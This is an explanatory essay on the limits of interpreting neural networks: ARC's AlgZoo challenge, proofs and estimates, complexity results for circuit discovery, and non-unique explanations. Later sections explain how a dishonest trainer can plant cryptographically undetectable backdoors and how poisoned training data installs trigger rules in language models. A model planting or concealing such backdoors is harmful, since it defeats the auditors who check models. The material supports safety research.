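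ARC extended this idea to a hand-built network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. This shows that the method can solve the task, but not that the trained network uses it throughout. The hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to parts of the hand-built one. The hand-built network also makes far fewer mistakes, so it can't explain why the trained network is wrong 4.7% of the time.

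Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections and no obvious role. The five descriptions are only approximate, and their errors grow as the neurons become more complicated. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy from these descriptions, although anyone can measure it to within about 0.2 percentage points by running the network on ten thousand random sequences.

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that does as well as sampling for the same amount of computing. To guard against lucky guesses, it suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the method's squared error over many noisy versions of the network.

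### Attempts since January 2026

Two readers worked on the 432-parameter network and reported their progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One fitted a formula to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance in what the neurons compute from the previous state, or about 95% for some subsets of the data. But the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce it, and had not examined the other neurons or how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

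The other reader, Keane, looked at the whole network. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so the network needs the unexplained neurons too. Keane found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network processes the sequence, and that the output weights convert the angle on this spiral into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size helps the network distinguish the largest number from the second-largest.

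When Keane replaced every input except the two largest with zeros, accuracy rose to 100%. That made the mechanism easier to see, but it also suggests that the network's errors come from the eight smaller inputs. A description based only on the two largest inputs would then leave out the source of the errors, so it couldn't be used to estimate the network's accuracy.

Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. This reduces the network to a linear calculation for each possible pair of positions of the two largest numbers. Another commenter asked for a mechanistic estimate based on this analysis, and Keane replied that one was close, but the thread doesn't contain one. Such an estimate would have to deduce from the weights the correlations that Keane observed by running the network.

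The software library *candle-mi 0.1.8* also uses the name "surprise accounting" for a function that tests explanations of AlgZoo networks. The function runs a network on random inputs and counts how often the network's answers match those of a proposed explanation. This is a prediction test on samples, the weakest of the five tests, and it doesn't count bits.

### Proofs and estimates for larger networks

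A mathematical proof is the most reliable way to derive a network's accuracy from an explanation of how it works. According to ARC, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives several proofs that a small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers has at least a certain accuracy.

The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the network's exact accuracy. The shortest proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. Proofs that use some knowledge of how the network works fall between the two. A better explanation allows a shorter proof of the same bound, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. Proof length therefore measures how well the network is understood, and a wrong explanation can't produce a valid proof.

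A proof must allow for the worst case of everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which changes a logit by up to 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, for a total of 1. If they are independent, they will mostly cancel, and the total will usually be about 0.1. ARC doubts that proofs can work for large networks because the gap between the worst case and the truth grows with the number of ignored effects.

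ARC prefers what it calls a heuristic explanation, which assumes that effects are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For the transformer in the compact-proofs paper, such an explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. Unlike a proof, however, a heuristic estimate will be wrong if a hidden connection makes the small effects add up.

The most successful estimates so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of fully connected networks with random weights, without running any inputs through them. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages of the activations and the correlations between them. Versions that use more compute also track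 finer details of the activations' distribution.

For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions had around 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computing when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when they had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples will usually include no events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, so sampling is useless for estimating how often they happen. The method's typical error was less than 30% even for events a hundred times rarer than that. Deducing a network's behaviour has the most practical value for such rare events, because ordinary testing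 is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in half a million runs.

None of this applies yet to the 432-parameter network, which is only 16 neurons wide and has trained weights. The method assumes that the weights have no special structure, but training creates it. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks using their estimates, the results were slightly worse than with ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random as the networks learned.

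ARC hopes to record structure as training creates it and give this information to the estimator. One ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure this way, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

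## What cannot be recovered by inspection

ARC may yet explain its 16-neuron network, since nobody has proved the task impossible. Mathematicians have proved such limits for some other questions about programs and networks. There may be no general method of answering the question, every method may take too long, someone may have hidden the answer, or several answers may fit the evidence equally well. Long running times and competing answers affect networks trained in the ordinary way. Hiding an answer requires an adversary, and the lack of a general method affects programs but not networks of fixed size.

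### Questions that no procedure can answer

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no procedure can always determine from a program's code whether the program prints the word "attack" on at least one input.

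The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a detector could always determine whether a program will print "attack". To find out whether a program Q stops, someone could write a new program that runs Q silently and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word only if Q stops, so the detector could be used to determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such detector can exist.

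Rice's theorem applies only to what a program does, so anyone can still check whether a file contains the value 9500, as Symantec did with Stuxnet. The theorem also rules out only methods that work for every program, so Michaud and colleagues could still prove that one particular program adds ten-bit numbers correctly.

The theorem does not apply to a neural network of fixed size, because the network performs a fixed number of operations on each input and then stops. If it has finitely many possible inputs, the analyst can in principle try them all, but there can be too many to check in practice. The Jane Street network accepts 55 characters, which allows about 5 × 10⁷⁸ texts using only lower-case letters and spaces. Checking them at a billion texts a second would take more than 10⁶² years.

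Rice's theorem applies again if the network is part of a system that can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes, as an idealised language-model agent could. Real storage is finite, but it still allows far too many possible states to check in practice.

### Questions that take too long

An analyst usually wants something more specific than a check of every input, such as the smallest circuit that carries out a behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how the computation needed for such searches grows with the size of a fully connected network. They call a set of neurons sufficient if it gives the network's output even when all the other neurons are removed. The whole network meets this definition, so the hard part is finding a small set.

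A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The other labels in this table mark problems that have no known algorithm of this kind, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
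| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete, but tractable if the group is small | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit is sufficient and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | Tractable | Unknown |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Tractable | Unknown |

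Finding a small circuit for one input is NP-complete, so a proposed circuit is easy to check but hard to find. When the circuit has to work for all inputs, even checking it is hard, because the analyst has to rule out a failure on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on test data and then fail elsewhere.

Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even in shallow networks, and even when the analyst wants only a very small circuit. For example, a network of 10,000 neurons contains about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of ten. No efficient algorithm can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. These results rest on the standard assumption that the problems believed to be hard have no efficient algorithms.

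Finding a sufficient circuit is tractable if the circuit need not be minimal. Suppose the analyst removes neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and it needs the last neuron removed. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may still contain any number of superfluous neurons. Adolfi and colleagues point out that ACDC, one of the search methods that Geng and colleagues tested, works in much the same way. It is therefore unlikely to find the smallest circuit, though the circuit it finds can still be useful.

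For a single neuron, finding the smallest set of input features that determines the output is tractable, according to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is already hard for a network with one hidden layer.

These results concern the worst case, so trained networks could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that possibility but say the experimental evidence so far is against it. The results also don't rule out success by an analyst with a good guess about the structure. Nanda and colleagues found the key frequencies with a Fourier transform, which takes a fraction of a second, and never needed the smallest circuit. The amount of computation a search needs also doesn't explain every failure. The 16 hidden neurons in ARC's network form only 65,536 subsets, and a computer could test them all, but the tests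 wouldn't show what any of them does.

### Answers that someone has hidden

People can also use hard problems to hide information. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given the output for a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that produces it. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist but haven't proved it. The MD5 network relied on one, so Alex could read all 16 target values but still needed hints to find the password.

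Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is hard to understand. The code of a perfectly obfuscated program would reveal nothing beyond what someone could learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program.

The argument uses two programs and two long random secrets, a and b. Program C outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program's code as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only submit inputs will almost certainly never guess a, so both programs will seem to output 0 every time. Someone who has the code, however scrambled, can give C's code to D and get 1, so the code reveals a fact that the outputs alone would not.

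The theorem shows only that some programs must reveal something, so a given program may still hide what the analyst wants to know. Cryptographers then pursued a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Garg and colleagues proposed the first general candidate in 2013, and Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one from well-studied assumptions in 2020. The known constructions are far too slow for everyday software, but in principle they could permanently hide any constant that depends on how a program is written rather than on what it computes.

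A dishonest trainer can also hide behaviour in a learned model. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than guessing. They proved two results under standard cryptographic assumptions:

- a trainer can give any model a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who can only query the model;
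- for certain training methods, a trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data.

The result for full access covers methods that learn over random features, not the usual training of a transformer. It still rules out a scanner guaranteed to work on every model from an untrusted source. For example, Khilar's scan of fine-tuned weights can find a trigger but can't certify that there is none.

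### Why poisoned data alone cannot hide a trigger

Most backdoors studied in language models come from poisoned training examples, and these are easier to recover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose trigger is a rule, such as a writing style, that covers an unlimited number of inputs. The training data conveys this rule only through labels that mark which examples are triggers.

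If the attacker needs 1,000 labelled examples to install the rule, a defender with 1,000 such examples from the same distribution can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises triggers as reliably as the attacker's. This works because the attacker's training used no other information about the rule. The attacker therefore cannot use this procedure to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from the same number of examples.

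Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the key was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key turned the rule into a standard hard problem from cryptography.

The proof makes the large assumption that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. Khilar had none, and neither did the teams in Anthropic's auditing game. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers so rare that nobody collects a representative sample. The result also does not cover detecting a backdoor. But it narrows the cryptographic threat, because an attacker who wants cryptographic protection must control something other than the labels, such as the weights themselves or the random numbers used in training.

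### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even a network that nobody has tampered with can have more than one explanation. Some analysts find a circuit and then work out what it computes, while others start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations that passed the same tests, including different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and different algorithms that fitted the same network.

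*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network reads X, which is 0 or 1, copies it to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. An analyst who sets A to zero finds that B is enough to produce the correct output, while one who sets B to zero finds the same of A.

| Explanation | Correct on ordinary inputs | Output predicted for X = 0 with A forced to 1 | Output predicted for X = 0 with B forced to 1 |
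|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | – | 1 | 1 |

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple and both wrong. Forcing each neuron to 1 resolves the ambiguity, so it came from too little testing. In larger networks, however, a backup may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it. In the networks that Méloux and colleagues searched, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one circuit. When inferring rewards, a preference for simplicity also can't distinguish an agent's goal from its opposite.

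### When the mapping is too flexible

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a popular test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The analyst chooses a variable in the algorithm and trains a reversible map that transforms a layer's activations, with part of the result reserved for that variable. The analyst then replaces this part with its value from another input, reverses the map, and runs the rest of the network. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change just as the algorithm's would. The test's score is the share of cases in which it does.

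The definition behind this test allows any reversible map. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no further restriction, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task, provided that

- the possible inputs can be listed (they may be infinite in number);
- each layer keeps all the information about the input;
- each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
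- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

A flexible map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If the activations still identify the input, the map can calculate the variable from them and then produce activations that make the network give the desired answer.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that can't do the task. In one task, a language model reads about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and must name the one who receives something from the other. With a flexible map, the test gave perfect scores for models with random weights. An analyst who looked only at the score would conclude that an untrained network had a method for identifying the recipient. One proposed algorithm for a different task never scored much above 50%, even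 with a flexible map, so the experiments didn't reproduce the theorem's result for every algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suspect that this map was still not powerful enough.

Restricting the map to linear changes of coordinates removes much of the problem. During training of a 410-million-parameter model, the score with a linear map rose roughly as the model got better at the task, while a flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. This is a good practical reason to prefer linear maps, but it doesn't show that networks store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is stored nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too.

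One could also test whether an explanation holds on new inputs, but the result depends on how those inputs differ from the training inputs. The flexible maps passed on new sentences but failed on names that had not appeared in training. A map that has only memorised names should fail the second test, so that test is far more informative.

Probes can also pass on new inputs because the words themselves carry enough information for some of it to survive a random network. *Dead Salmons* reports that probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model, on sentences they had not seen. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Running the same analysis on randomised networks is a useful check, and 20 copies are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level.

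Checks based on linearity, new inputs and random baselines can each rule out bad explanations, but none guarantees that only one will remain. But the analyst may not need to settle on one. Researchers still disagree about whether addition networks use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, yet they agree on the frequencies because both explanations include them.

### Full or partial understanding

These limits bear on a dispute throughout 2025 and 2026 over how much of a network researchers should try to explain. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete mechanistic understanding, from pragmatic interpretability, which works on tasks chosen as stand-ins for safety problems.

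*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side, arguing that a network has no single correct explanation because predicting outputs and controlling behaviour call for different descriptions. Once researchers have stated what they want to know and which kinds of explanation they will accept, the best explanation can be determined objectively, and they should report every explanation that fits. The paper adds that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, so a complete account could be correct but give no insight. The complexity results also support the pragmatic position, since several of the modest questions are tractable, unlike the ideal ones.

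In its work on *AlgZoo*, ARC argues for full understanding because a partial explanation may miss the cause of a network's errors. Its standard, the mechanistic estimate, also avoids part of the uniqueness problem. Two explanations that yield the right error rate would both pass, and nobody would have to decide which is the true algorithm.

The advantage of the pragmatic side's methods is that they already run on language models, whereas ARC claims full understanding only of networks with at most a few dozen parameters. But a method can run on a large model without being useful. On AuditBench, the tools that helped most didn't use the model's internals. *Dead Salmons* itself warns that a practical benchmark can reward a meaningless method if nobody compares the method with a random baseline.

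How much of a network an analyst needs to understand depends on what they want to know. A partial explanation can show that a network uses frequency 14, or that a particular phrase triggers a backdoor, but not that the model has no other trigger, because one could be in the unexplained part. A full explanation could rule out other triggers in an honestly trained network. If the trainer was dishonest, the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues means that the analyst may be unable to rule them out even with every weight.
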